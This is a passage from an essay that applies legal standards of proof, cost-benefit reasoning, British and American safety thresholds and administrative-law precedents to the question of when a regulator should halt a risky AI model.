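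Viscusi had people read about different versions of a company and decide whether to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victims. When the company had done no analysis and thought the risk insignificant, 85% wanted punitive damages, and their median award was $1 million. When the company had valued each life at $800,000, the compensation that courts had awarded, and concluded that a safety change cost too much, the median award was $3.5 million. When it used $3 million per life, the government's figure at the time, the median rose to $10 million. Viscusi suspects that jurors took the company's figure as an anchor and felt they had to exceed it.

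The mock jurors may have been partly right about the law. Under standard instructions on punitive damages, jurors decide whether the defendant knew of a grave danger and disregarded it. The company with no analysis did not think the danger was serious, whereas the others had estimated the expected deaths and gone ahead. But this test doesn't explain why a company that placed a higher value on lives should pay more.

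Real juries have reacted similarly. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a fuel-tank fire, though a judge later cut the sum to about $1.1 billion. The claimants had used a 1973 internal memo that valued a life at $200,000 and the prevention of such fires at about $2.20 per new car. In 2014 the company recalled millions of cars over faulty ignition switches, and the 315-page report of its internal investigation contained no mention of a study of the switch's safety. Viscusi thinks carmakers stopped doing such studies because of the earlier verdicts. That is plausible, but the lack of a study is only weak evidence of the reason for it.

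AI developers have the same incentive. In the running example, the developer might record that halting would cost $10 million and save an expected $1 million. If 50 people then died, a lawyer could tell the jury that the company had put a price on those lives and decided they were not worth it. A competitor that had written only "very unlikely" would have no such calculation on record. Anthropic and Google both state their safety tests in words, though perhaps because they doubt that anyone can justify a number.

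A developer is also safer in court stating a low probability of harm than a high one. Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* reports five experiments with 1,046 people, who judged a defendant more harshly when the stated probability of harm was higher, even if the precaution would have cost more than it saved. *Framing negligence* (Choshen-Hillel, Guttel and Harel, 2022) found that people care less about efficiency when the defendant was seeking a gain than when it was trying to avoid a loss, so a cost comparison would not help a commercial developer much.

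Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies whose analyses use the government's methods and the value it assigns to a life. If the analysis showed that a precaution cost more than it was worth, victims could not use the analysis as evidence against the company. For AI, this would reward low estimates. The developer in the running example would be protected if it put the risk at 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 50. Victims could also lose access to the internal documents that best expose bad faith, as such documents did in the tobacco case. A legislature could instead require every developer to file an estimate and its inputs, so that none could stay silent. Nobody has tested whether juries would be more lenient towards a developer whose estimate was required by law.

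It may help a company to explain how it used its risk analysis. In Viscusi's second experiment, with 206 people, the company said that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements and that it had spent the money on changes that might save more lives. Seventy-six percent wanted punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million, the same as for the company that had done no analysis.

### Which presentations help

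The best-supported remedy for misread probabilities is to restate them as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in an imagined group. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave criminal case files with DNA evidence to 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals in Berlin. When the files stated the evidence as probabilities, 13% of the professionals and fewer than 1% of the students correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA. With natural frequencies, 68% of the professionals and 44% of the students did. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller average gain across many studies, from about 4% correct to 24%, so most people still got the answer wrong.

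The forms below all describe the developer's estimate, and the effects come from other fields.

| Form | The developer's estimate | Measured effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.01% a year | 56% of mock jurors near-certain of a DNA match (Times Higher Education) |
| Simple frequency | 1 in 10,000 a year | 10% near-certain in the same experiment |
| Natural frequencies | Of 10,000 such deployments, the argument is sound in 9,500, and about 1 of those ends in catastrophe; it is flawed in 500, and about 5 of those do | Correct answers rose from under 1% to 44% among law students |
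| Lifetime risk | About 1 in 1,000 over ten years | 39% would use seat belts more, against 10% for risk per trip |
| Words with a range | "Exceptionally unlikely (below 1%)" | Readings closer to the intended range than with words alone |

Natural frequencies helped people reach a correct answer, whereas the seat-belt figures and Koehler's DNA statistics changed attitudes without showing which attitude was right, so these effects can't be compared on one scale. The natural-frequency version suits a safety case because it shows that most of the risk comes from flawed arguments, and makes it hard to mistake the 5% for the chance of catastrophe. But it can make a guess look like a record of real deployments, so the developer should state that nobody has observed 10,000 deployments and that the 5 in 500 is a judgement.

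Teaching the mathematics in court works less well. Nautilus' *The Odds of Innocence* describes a trial where the statistician Peter Donnelly led the court through Bayes' theorem with calculators. When the calculators should have shown 31.6, the judge said his showed zero. Legal instructions have a poor record too. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions for calculating damages.

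The most reliable protection against hindsight bias may be to judge a developer's precautions before the outcome is known. A regulator could record at release whether the precautions looked adequate on the available evidence. After a catastrophe, a court could read that record instead of trying to imagine how they had looked beforehand.

A regulator could also test summaries of safety cases before relying on them. It could give different versions of a one-page summary to a few hundred people, including hearing officers, and ask them what a figure of 95% refers to, what period the risk covers and whether a figure of 1 in 10,000 is an upper limit or a best guess. If most readers answered incorrectly, the developer should have to rewrite the summary before anyone used it to make a decision.

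## How sure a decision-maker must be before acting

A court or regulator that understands a risk estimate must still decide whether it is high enough to act on. In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan proposed an answer from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A court can err by acting when it should not or by failing to act when it should. The worse the first error is compared with the second, the surer the court must be before it acts.

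### Deriving the threshold

Call p the probability that the case for acting is true, for instance that a defendant is guilty. Acting is then a mistake with probability 1 − p, and doing nothing is a mistake with probability p. Multiplying each probability by the cost of the mistake gives an expected cost, so acting is the better choice when

p × C(wrongful inaction) > (1 − p) × C(wrongful action)

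which rearranges to

p > C(wrongful action) / [C(wrongful action) + C(wrongful inaction)]

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives the same threshold using Kaplan's own formula, 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The ratio compares how bad the mistakes are, not how often they happen. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which is the "more likely than not" standard of most civil cases. Treating them as equal makes some sense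 in civil cases because somebody has to bear the loss either way, whereas a criminal court can decide to punish nobody. If a shopper who slipped in a supermarket loses her case, for example, she pays for her broken wrist herself.

In the running example, an unnecessary halt costs $10 million. Failing to halt before a catastrophe costs a net $9.99 billion, which is the $10 billion loss minus the $10 million saved by not halting. The threshold for halting is therefore 10 / (10 + 9,990), or 1 in 1,000. A regulator that halts a model above 0.1% can be following the same rule as a jury that convicts only above 91%.

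The result depends as much on the costs as on the probability. If hospitals and businesses relied on the model and halting it cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 10, and even the opposing expert's estimate of 1 in 50 would not justify a halt. If attackers switched to a rival's model, so that the halt removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An adjudicator should therefore examine the $10 million estimate for the cost of a halt as carefully as the probability.

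High stakes alone do not justify requiring stronger proof, although courts often talk as if they did. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying the harm from wrongly acting and the harm from wrongly failing to act by the same number does not change the threshold of proof.

### Effects on future conduct

Kaplan's formula takes people's behaviour as given, but Kaplow objects that much of the law exists to change it. Fining a developer for last year's release cannot undo the release, so the fine matters mainly because other developers will expect the same treatment. A lower standard of proof deters more of the dangerous releases, but it also deters harmless ones, because courts will mistakenly fine more developers whose releases were harmless. The best standard depends on how many releases of each kind it prevents and on what society gains or loses from preventing each one.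 A court could know all of this and still not know whether the developer in front of it probably did wrong.

A stricter standard of proof can lead to more innocent parties being punished if it weakens deterrence. Suppose 100 accidents a year lead to investigations, and 5% of those investigations end with a penalty for the wrong company, for a total of five wrongful penalties. A stricter standard might cut the error rate to 4%, but if weaker deterrence let the number of accidents rise to 150, there would be six.

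For decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear plant or approve a drug, Kaplow's view is much closer to Kaplan's. Kaplow compares these decisions to medical ones. A doctor may recommend a cheap, harmless vitamin on a small chance that it will help, but will want to be nearly certain before starting a dangerous cancer treatment. Nobody would set a 50% threshold for both. By the same reasoning, the probability of harm that justifies a refusal should be "very low when acts posed great harm", and a driving examiner should want more assurance about someone who will drive lorries full of hazardous chemicals than about an ordinary motorist.

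Halting an AI model, like withdrawing a driving licence, has an immediate effect and also influences later behaviour. The order stops the model and changes what companies build next. If regulators can halt models easily, developers have more reason to pay for safeguards, but investors have less reason to fund useful models. Kaplow admits that the quantities needed to set an ideal threshold are hard to measure, so the 1 in 1,000 threshold is best treated as a starting point, which these effects could justify raising or lowering.

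### When the size of the risk is itself uncertain

So far, p has been the chance of the catastrophe. But a rule that lets an official halt any model whose yearly risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 requires proof that the risk exceeds that threshold, not that the catastrophe will happen. This difference can reverse the outcome.

Say an adjudicator has heard both sides and gives 70% credence, or degree of belief, to the developer's 1 in 10,000 and 30% to the opposing expert's 1 in 50. The expected risk is the average of the two, weighted by credence:

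0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.00607

The adjudicator's overall probability of harm is about 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for acting. The expected loss from deployment is about $61 million, compared with $10 million for a halt. But the claim that "the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000" is true only if the opposing expert is right, which the adjudicator thinks is only 30% likely.

If the adjudicator thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, a regulator who bears the burden of proof loses at "more likely than not" or any higher standard. If the developer bears the burden, it has to show that the risk does not exceed 1 in 1,000, which the adjudicator thinks is 70% likely. The developer then wins at "more likely than not" but loses at "clear and convincing" if that means about 75%, a figure that Kaplow says some people loosely attach to the phrase. There is no official figure,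 and a judge who read the phrase as 65% would let the developer win.

The cost formula also determines how sure the adjudicator should be. Halting a model with a yearly risk of 1 in 50 costs $10 million and avoids an expected loss of $200 million, a net gain of $190 million. Halting one with a risk of 1 in 10,000 costs the same but avoids an expected loss of only $1 million, a net loss of $9 million. The adjudicator should therefore halt deployment if its credence in the expert's figure of 1 in 50 exceeds 9 / (9 + 190), or about 4.5%. A "more likely than not" standard requires about eleven times that credence. With the burden on the regulator, that standard would allow deployment up to an expected risk of about 1 in 100, ten times the limit the law was supposed to enforce.

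A legislature could close the gap by requiring the developer to show with about 95% probability that its model is under the limit. The exact threshold for this example is 95.5%, but other pairs of estimates would need different thresholds. The legislature could instead define the risk as the expected risk, averaged over all the credible estimates. The adjudicator in the example would then find a risk of 6 in 1,000 and order a halt. This is the better solution because it makes the legal question the same as the practical one. A serious weakness is that a very high estimate can dominate the average even when the adjudicator gives it little credence.

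The gap also shrinks if the official can do something milder than halting the model. A regulator can order intermediate measures, whereas a criminal court must either convict or acquit. A safeguard that cost $1 million a year and removed 90% of the risk would be worth its price at any expected risk above about 1 in 9,000. At an expected risk of 6 in 1,000, it would leave an expected loss of about $6 million. Adding the price of the safeguard brings the total to about $7 million, which is less than the cost of a halt.

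Adjudicators may also disagree about what "more likely than not" means. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that it is a ratio between probabilities, not an absolute threshold of 0.5. The two readings can give different results when there is a third estimate. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, and the adjudicator gives 40% credence to the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000, 30% to the regulator's estimate of 1 in 50 and 30% to an intermediate figure of 1 in 500. The risk is then 60% likely to exceed the limit, so the regulator wins under the absolute threshold. An adjudicator who compared only the two sides' own estimates would find for the developer, by 40 to 30. A law with a numerical limit should require adjudicators to decide whether the risk exceeds that limit. Otherwise, a party could win by splitting its opponent's support among several figures.

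### Where tolerable-risk levels come from

Besides comparing costs, there are two other ways to choose a limit, described in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a guide to how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions. One is to give everyone a right to a certain level of protection, whatever it costs. The other is to require the best available safety technology, regardless of cost or benefit. HSE combines all three. Above an upper limit, it treats a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below a much lower limit, it usually asks for nothing more. In between, people may run the risk only if they have made it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the safety it adds.

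HSE based its limits on the risks that British people already tolerated, as it had explained in earlier guidance on nuclear power stations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now publishes that guidance.

| Risk | Yearly limit | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted; only fishermen and small groups such as divers ran more |
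| Death of a member of the public, from one large plant | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit, because the public has no choice; also the average risk of dying on the roads |
| The same, for new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | The Barnes report on the proposed Hinkley Point C station |
| Level needing little further action | 1 in a million | About the risk of electrocution at home |
| One accident killing 50 or more, at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | The installations on Canvey Island |

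The last limit concerns the same number of deaths as the running example. HSE had calculated that improvements to the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames, had cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed HSE's reports, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable. HSE later proposed the same frequency as the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The limit is therefore based on a single political decision about Canvey Island, which gives it some democratic authority but little scientific basis.

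The developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is tolerable under that limit, though the developer would still have to look for further precautions. The expert's 1 in 50 is a hundred times the limit, and the adjudicator's expected risk of 6 in 1,000 is thirty times the limit. The limit can also rule out a deployment that a comparison of costs would allow. At an expected risk of 1 in 2,000, deployment has an expected loss of $5 million, half the cost of a halt, but HSE would call the risk intolerable. People who would have to live with the danger may reasonably want that extra protection, since most of the savings go to others.

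HSE warns against using its figures mechanically. It says the limit for 50 deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations, and might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise careless use of the figures in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. HSE also says its limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most industries do far better. In construction, for example, the yearly death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000. Public concern can also matter more than the size of the risk. The chance of dying from a domestic gas accident was only about 1 in 1.5 million, yet HSE took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

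The limit is also hard to borrow because it covers only one site. If 20 AI models each carried a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, the chance that at least one of them would cause such a catastrophe would be about 1 in 250 each year. Guidance on the ONR website acknowledges this problem for a fleet of nuclear reactors. It still sets the limit for each plant, because officials have to approve plants one at a time and cannot know how risky future designs will be. An AI regulator would not know how risky future models will be either.

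In 1986, American nuclear regulators set safety goals relative to the risks people already faced. For the average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A second goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the first goal allowed a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million. Reading the 0.1% as the risk itself would overstate that limit by a factor of 2,000.

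The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that the policy statement "was not a regulation", though it influenced many regulatory decisions. In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to a later staff paper (NRC 1998). An official goal can therefore shape decisions for decades without being legally enforceable.

The Commission's newest licensing rules, Part 53, leave more to the applicant. Companies must demonstrate "an appropriate level of safety" using comprehensive measures of risk (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026), and they propose those measures and the targets themselves (Mondaq, *Navigating Nuclear*). The Commission also changed an earlier proposal on health objectives before issuing the final rule (American Nuclear Society, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*). Flexible targets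 suit unfamiliar reactor designs and might suit AI models too. But a developer that proposes its own limit has a reason to choose one it can meet, so an AI regulator that copied Part 53 would need the power and expertise to reject limits that are too lax.

### Who should carry the burden

Who bears the burden of proof matters in practice because the law has only a few standards of proof and the side with the burden loses when evidence is missing. In principle, requiring a regulator to show a 4.5% chance that a model is over the limit is the same as requiring the developer to show a 95.5% chance that it is not, but no legal standard is as low as 4.5%. AI bills divide the burden in different ways.

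*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep each major risk below a limit set by a regulator. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The developer would support its case with evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

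Wasil and colleagues defend placing the burden of proof on the developer partly by arguing that other dangerous industries already do so. American reactor designers, for example, have to show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues also treat ignorance as a danger in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the Challenger disaster that damage on earlier flights had been a warning, and that surviving it once didn't guarantee surviving it again. If nobody understands why a model behaves as it does, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When the developer bears the burden of proof, this lack of understanding counts against release.

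The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it can get the evidence most cheaply. With credences of 70% and 30%, the adjudicator's best choice is to halt, at a cost of $10 million. A perfect test of which estimate was right would reduce the expected cost to 0.7 × $1 million + 0.3 × $10 million, or $3.7 million, so it would be worth up to $6.3 million. The developer has the model, the usage records and the engineers, and could probably run a useful test for much less than an outsider. But if the regulator has the burden, a developer that is ahead by 70 to 30 wins without the test and could only lose by running it. Requiring the developer to reach 75% gives it a strong reason to run the test.

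Opponents reply that false alarms do much more harm than such examples suggest. The victims of an unnecessary halt include patients who would have been diagnosed earlier and small firms that built their products on the model. Officials may overlook these people because they are harder to identify than the victims of a catastrophe. Officials may also lose their careers for wrongly allowing a disaster, but they often face no criticism for wrongly blocking a useful product. That is a good reason to make regulators publish a numerical estimate of the harm a halt would cause.

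A government could also use its power against a company it dislikes. Kaplow thinks high standards of proof are especially valuable when the state may be pursuing its political opponents, because it can concentrate its resources on one target. But those cases are hard to tell from honest ones, and a high standard for all of them would protect dangerous models too. Quick court review and published reasons would probably protect companies with less risk to safety.

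A developer has to show only that the risk is below a limit, not that it is zero. The other main objection, that a developer cannot prove a negative, is therefore mistaken if taken literally. But it is still very hard to show that the risk is below a limit. Deployment records would take thousands of years to do so, which means the developer has to rely on argument, and the tools for that may not exist. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on the inner workings of AI models had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. A rule requiring such evidence at that time would have amounted to a ban.

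Nuclear regulators have found ways to keep the burden reasonable. British guidance on the Office for Nuclear Regulation's website says that no one can be certain of having considered everything, and that a plant need not cope with every imaginable natural event. It must withstand any earthquake with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10,000, and its main components must have extra strength beyond that. For safety-critical software, the inspectors would not accept a claimed failure rate lower than about 1 in 10,000 per use, however good the software looked, and they insisted on a simpler backup system. An AI regulator could likewise publish a list of attacks that every model must resist, require a safety margin beyond that list, and limit the reliability a developer can claim for any single safeguard.

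Whether the developer should bear the burden of proof may also depend on timing. HSE is stricter about proposed housing near a chemical plant than about housing already there, because refusing permission is much less disruptive than altering what people have built. Delaying an AI model is likewise least disruptive before release, when nobody depends on it. A sensible division would therefore put the whole burden on the developer before release. After release, the regulator would first have to show a credible danger, and the developer would then have to answer it.

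### The precautionary principle

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains the best-known official version of the precautionary principle. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This adds little to Kaplan's formula, which never required certainty. It is mainly useful for answering a developer who says that officials must wait until the science is settled. If the adjudicator has 30% credence that the risk is 1 in 50, that is already enough reason to act.

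A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this rule forbids everything, because the alternatives have dangers too. Halting an AI model might delay a medicine or move its users to a rival with worse safeguards, and nobody can show that those outcomes are safe either. Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes a related point about electricity, which kills several people a year in Britain but saves many more by powering lights, lifts and life-support machines.

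HSE's approach falls between these versions. When officials are too uncertain to estimate a risk in the usual way, they construct "credible scenarios" of how the harm could happen, ranging from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible. The more uncertain they are, the more pessimistic the scenario they use. For example, they may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, and control it strictly. Someone who alleges a new danger can support the claim by showing that the situation resembles others with a known substantial risk, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm would occur.

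This requirement excludes little that a serious opponent of the developer would want to argue. The opposing expert in the running example can meet it by describing how an attacker gets past the safeguards and what happens next, while a witness who says only that powerful technology is frightening does not meet it. The weak point is the choice of scenario, because an official who always picks the worst possible case is no longer weighing probabilities. HSE acknowledges that worst-case reasoning can systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and impose disproportionate costs. American courts have disagreed about how much evidence an official needs before taking precautions, most famously in the *Ethyl* and *Benzene* cases.

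HSE also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, but it accepts that the lack may be informative when people have searched thoroughly and persistently for the danger. Courts and regulators should treat a clean record in tests of an AI model the same way.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

As the harm grows, the threshold for acting falls, and the formula lets it fall to absurd levels. If a catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people alive, and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. A halt costing $10 million would then be worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 8 billion. Every model would fail that test, because no safety case could show that a risk is so low. The chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be millions of times greater.

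Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. Someone who argues only from the size of a possible disaster can exploit a regulator in the same way.

The reasoning also supports opposite actions equally well. A model with a 1 in 8 billion chance of ending humanity may have a similar chance of helping to stop a plague that would otherwise end it. Nobody has evidence that could show which probability is higher, so the two probabilities give no reason to prefer halting the model to releasing it. HSE says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood", but an adjudicator who applied that literally to extinction could approve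 neither a halt nor a release.

Decision-makers should not, however, dismiss every unlikely catastrophe this way. The 6 in 1,000 in the running example is thirty times the British limit for an industrial accident of the same size, and governments routinely act on risks of 1 in a million. Pascal's mugging is unreasonable because no evidence supports the probability and the argument depends entirely on the size of the harm. A figure of 1 in 100,000 based on measured attack rates deserves more attention than an invented figure of 1 in 100.

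This distinction matters most if the law adopts expected risk as its test. If a third witness testifies that a catastrophe this year is certain, and the adjudicator gives that claim a credence of 1 in 500 to avoid seeming closed-minded, this alone adds 2 in 1,000 to the expected risk and puts any model over the 1 in 1,000 limit. Requiring inputs that the other side can check would exclude this testimony, as well as any developer's unsupported claim of near-zero risk. If a single extreme estimate still decides the result, the adjudicator should calculate the expected risk without it and explain in the written decision why that witness's estimate should decide the case.

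## How courts review official findings about uncertain dangers

An official who orders a halt to an AI model should expect to defend the order in court. Judges usually ask only whether she had acceptable reasons for her view of the risk. Courts have disagreed for half a century about which reasons are acceptable when nobody can measure the danger.

### Judging the reasons, not the risk

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. They rarely review findings of risk *de novo*, which means deciding the question afresh, as if the agency had never ruled.

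The leading explanation of that phrase comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Road safety officials had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. They later dropped the order because most carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the officials because they had never explained why they did not require airbags instead. It said a decision is arbitrary if officials relied on factors that Congress did not want them to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by a difference of expert opinion.

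Judges normally apply these tests to the evidence officials had and the reasons they gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot later defend a decision with better reasons. A regulator who halted the model in the running example because of the opposing expert's estimate of 1 in 50, without discussing the developer's test results, could lose even if that estimate was right. If she explained why the tests did not settle the matter, the judge should uphold her order. The judge should also uphold the decision of a different regulator who chose 1 in 10,000 for good reasons and allowed deployment, so a court's approval is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

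Two recent Supreme Court decisions have adjusted this arrangement. For forty years before *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now interpret statutes themselves, but the Court said they still owe agencies deference on facts and policy. If a law lets an official halt a model that poses an "imminent" risk, judges will decide whether a 1 in 50 chance over a year can be imminent, but they will defer to the official on whether the chance is 1 in 50. Congress can also give officials some freedom on the legal question, for instance by letting them act when they think it "appropriate".

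In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to officials who study environmental harm under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The statute requires officials to study such harm but does not forbid them to cause it. Federal officials had written a study of more than 3,600 pages about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court faulted them for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed because officials may choose how far such a study goes, as long as the choice is reasonable. Several leading nuclear cases also arose under NEPA, and some might be decided differently today.

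### Acting before anyone can measure the harm

In the early 1970s the Reserve Mining Company dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and the people of Duluth drank the lake's water. Breathing asbestos causes cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking it did. A trial judge closed the company's plant in April 1974, and an appeals court let it reopen within days.

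In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the appeals court said it could not find that harm was more likely than not, but it still ordered the company to stop the dumping because the evidence raised a "reasonable medical concern" and the statute covered pollution that endangers health. Because the danger was uncertain and closing the plant at once would have put about 3,000 people out of work, the judges gave the company time to arrange to store its waste on land. The government had asked the courts themselves to act, so this was not strictly a review of an official finding.

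In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, reviewed an official finding about an uncertain danger. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered a gradual cut in the lead in petrol. People also absorbed lead from food, water and paint, and no study could isolate the harm from exhaust fumes. A maker of lead additives argued that the law, which covered emissions that "will endanger" health, required proof of actual harm. The court disagreed by five votes to four. It said that danger combines probability with severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify action. It also said that officials need not supply "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when the science is unsettled and the statute is meant to prevent harm.

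A regulator defending the 1 in 50 would cite *Ethyl* first, because it allows a finding to rest on several pieces of evidence that prove little separately. Later evidence supported the lead rule. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead in gasoline. Studies in Duluth, however, found no clear rise in cancer from the water. Both courts accepted that anyone who acts before the evidence is complete will sometimes act against a harm that never appears.

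Two of the judges who voted to uphold the lead rule disagreed about how courts should check technical work. David Bazelon thought that judges could not assess the science and should insist on procedures that expose it to criticism. Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether officials had reasoned sensibly. In an AI case, Bazelon's approach would make the developer disclose its inputs. But Leventhal's approach would still be needed, because a judge would have to understand why the failure probabilities of two safeguards that share a weakness cannot simply be multiplied.

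### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court required more of a regulator. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA assumed that no dose was safe and chose the lowest limit industry could meet, without finding that workers exposed to 10 parts per million faced a substantial danger.

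In the *Benzene* case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from one drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal.

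Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The agency could use cautious assumptions and did not have to prove the risk with certainty or calculate an exact probability. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the more-likely-than-not requirement put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

The two examples are also closer than they look, because one is a risk per drink and the other comes from regular exposure. Someone who drank eight glasses a day for seventy years would face a total risk of about 1 in 5,000, a fifth of the risk that Stevens thought might be significant. His numbers also describe the danger to one person. In the running example, a 1 in 50 annual chance of 50 deaths amounts to one expected death a year, or about 3 in a billion per person across the American population. A court that applied the *Benzene* examples mechanically would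 call even the opposing expert's estimate trivial. An AI law that uses the phrase "significant risk" should therefore define it as the chance of the catastrophe, not each person's chance of dying in it.

In 1987 OSHA estimated that a working lifetime of exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra deaths from leukaemia among every 1,000 workers, and it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million that the Supreme Court had struck down in 1980. The estimate made the rule much easier to defend, but workers had waited seven years for the lower limit.

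### Predictions at the edge of science

Government lawyers like to quote *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of nuclear waste for use in licensing reactors, and it assumed that the waste would release no radiation once sealed underground. Nobody could know this, since no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. It said judges should generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

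The Supreme Court also relied on how the Commission had handled its figure of zero, which matters because that sentence alone would let an official adopt almost any figure. The Commission had discussed the uncertainty openly, used the figure for a limited purpose, and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation that could offset it. A regulator who borrowed the developer's 1 in 10,000 without mentioning its weak inputs would have done none of these things, so *Baltimore Gas* would protect that regulator's decision much less.

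The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost a case in which it had cited uncertainty as a reason not to study a danger. After the attacks of September 2001, a group of Californians asked it to study the effects of a terrorist attack on a proposed storage site for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The Commission refused, partly because nobody could put a meaningful number on the chance of an attack. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that reasoning. The court reasoned that the Commission was already spending heavily on protecting plants from terrorists, so it evidently did not think the danger negligible, and that it could describe how an attack might unfold without knowing how likely one was.

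In 2009 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, disagreed in a case about a plant in New Jersey, because it thought that a terrorist's decision to attack broke the causal link between the licence and the harm. That reasoning would be a serious problem for an AI regulator relying on similar statutory language, since nearly every route to mass harm through misuse involves someone deciding to attack. *Seven County* may have strengthened the Third Circuit's position. The better solution is a statute that expressly covers misuse.

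In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made the opposite mistake of considering only probability. It had concluded that power stations could safely store spent fuel for sixty years after their licences expired. It found that a fire in a cooling pool was very unlikely, but did not examine how bad one would be. The D.C. Circuit held that officials must consider probability and consequences together, unless the probability is effectively zero. It also rejected the Commission's reasoning about leaks, which relied on past leaks having done little harm. The Commission stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it wrote a fuller study, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2016.

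On this reasoning, an official could not clear a model by writing that a catastrophe was "very unlikely". Because the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is small but not zero, she would have to say how many people a catastrophe might kill and why that chance was acceptable.

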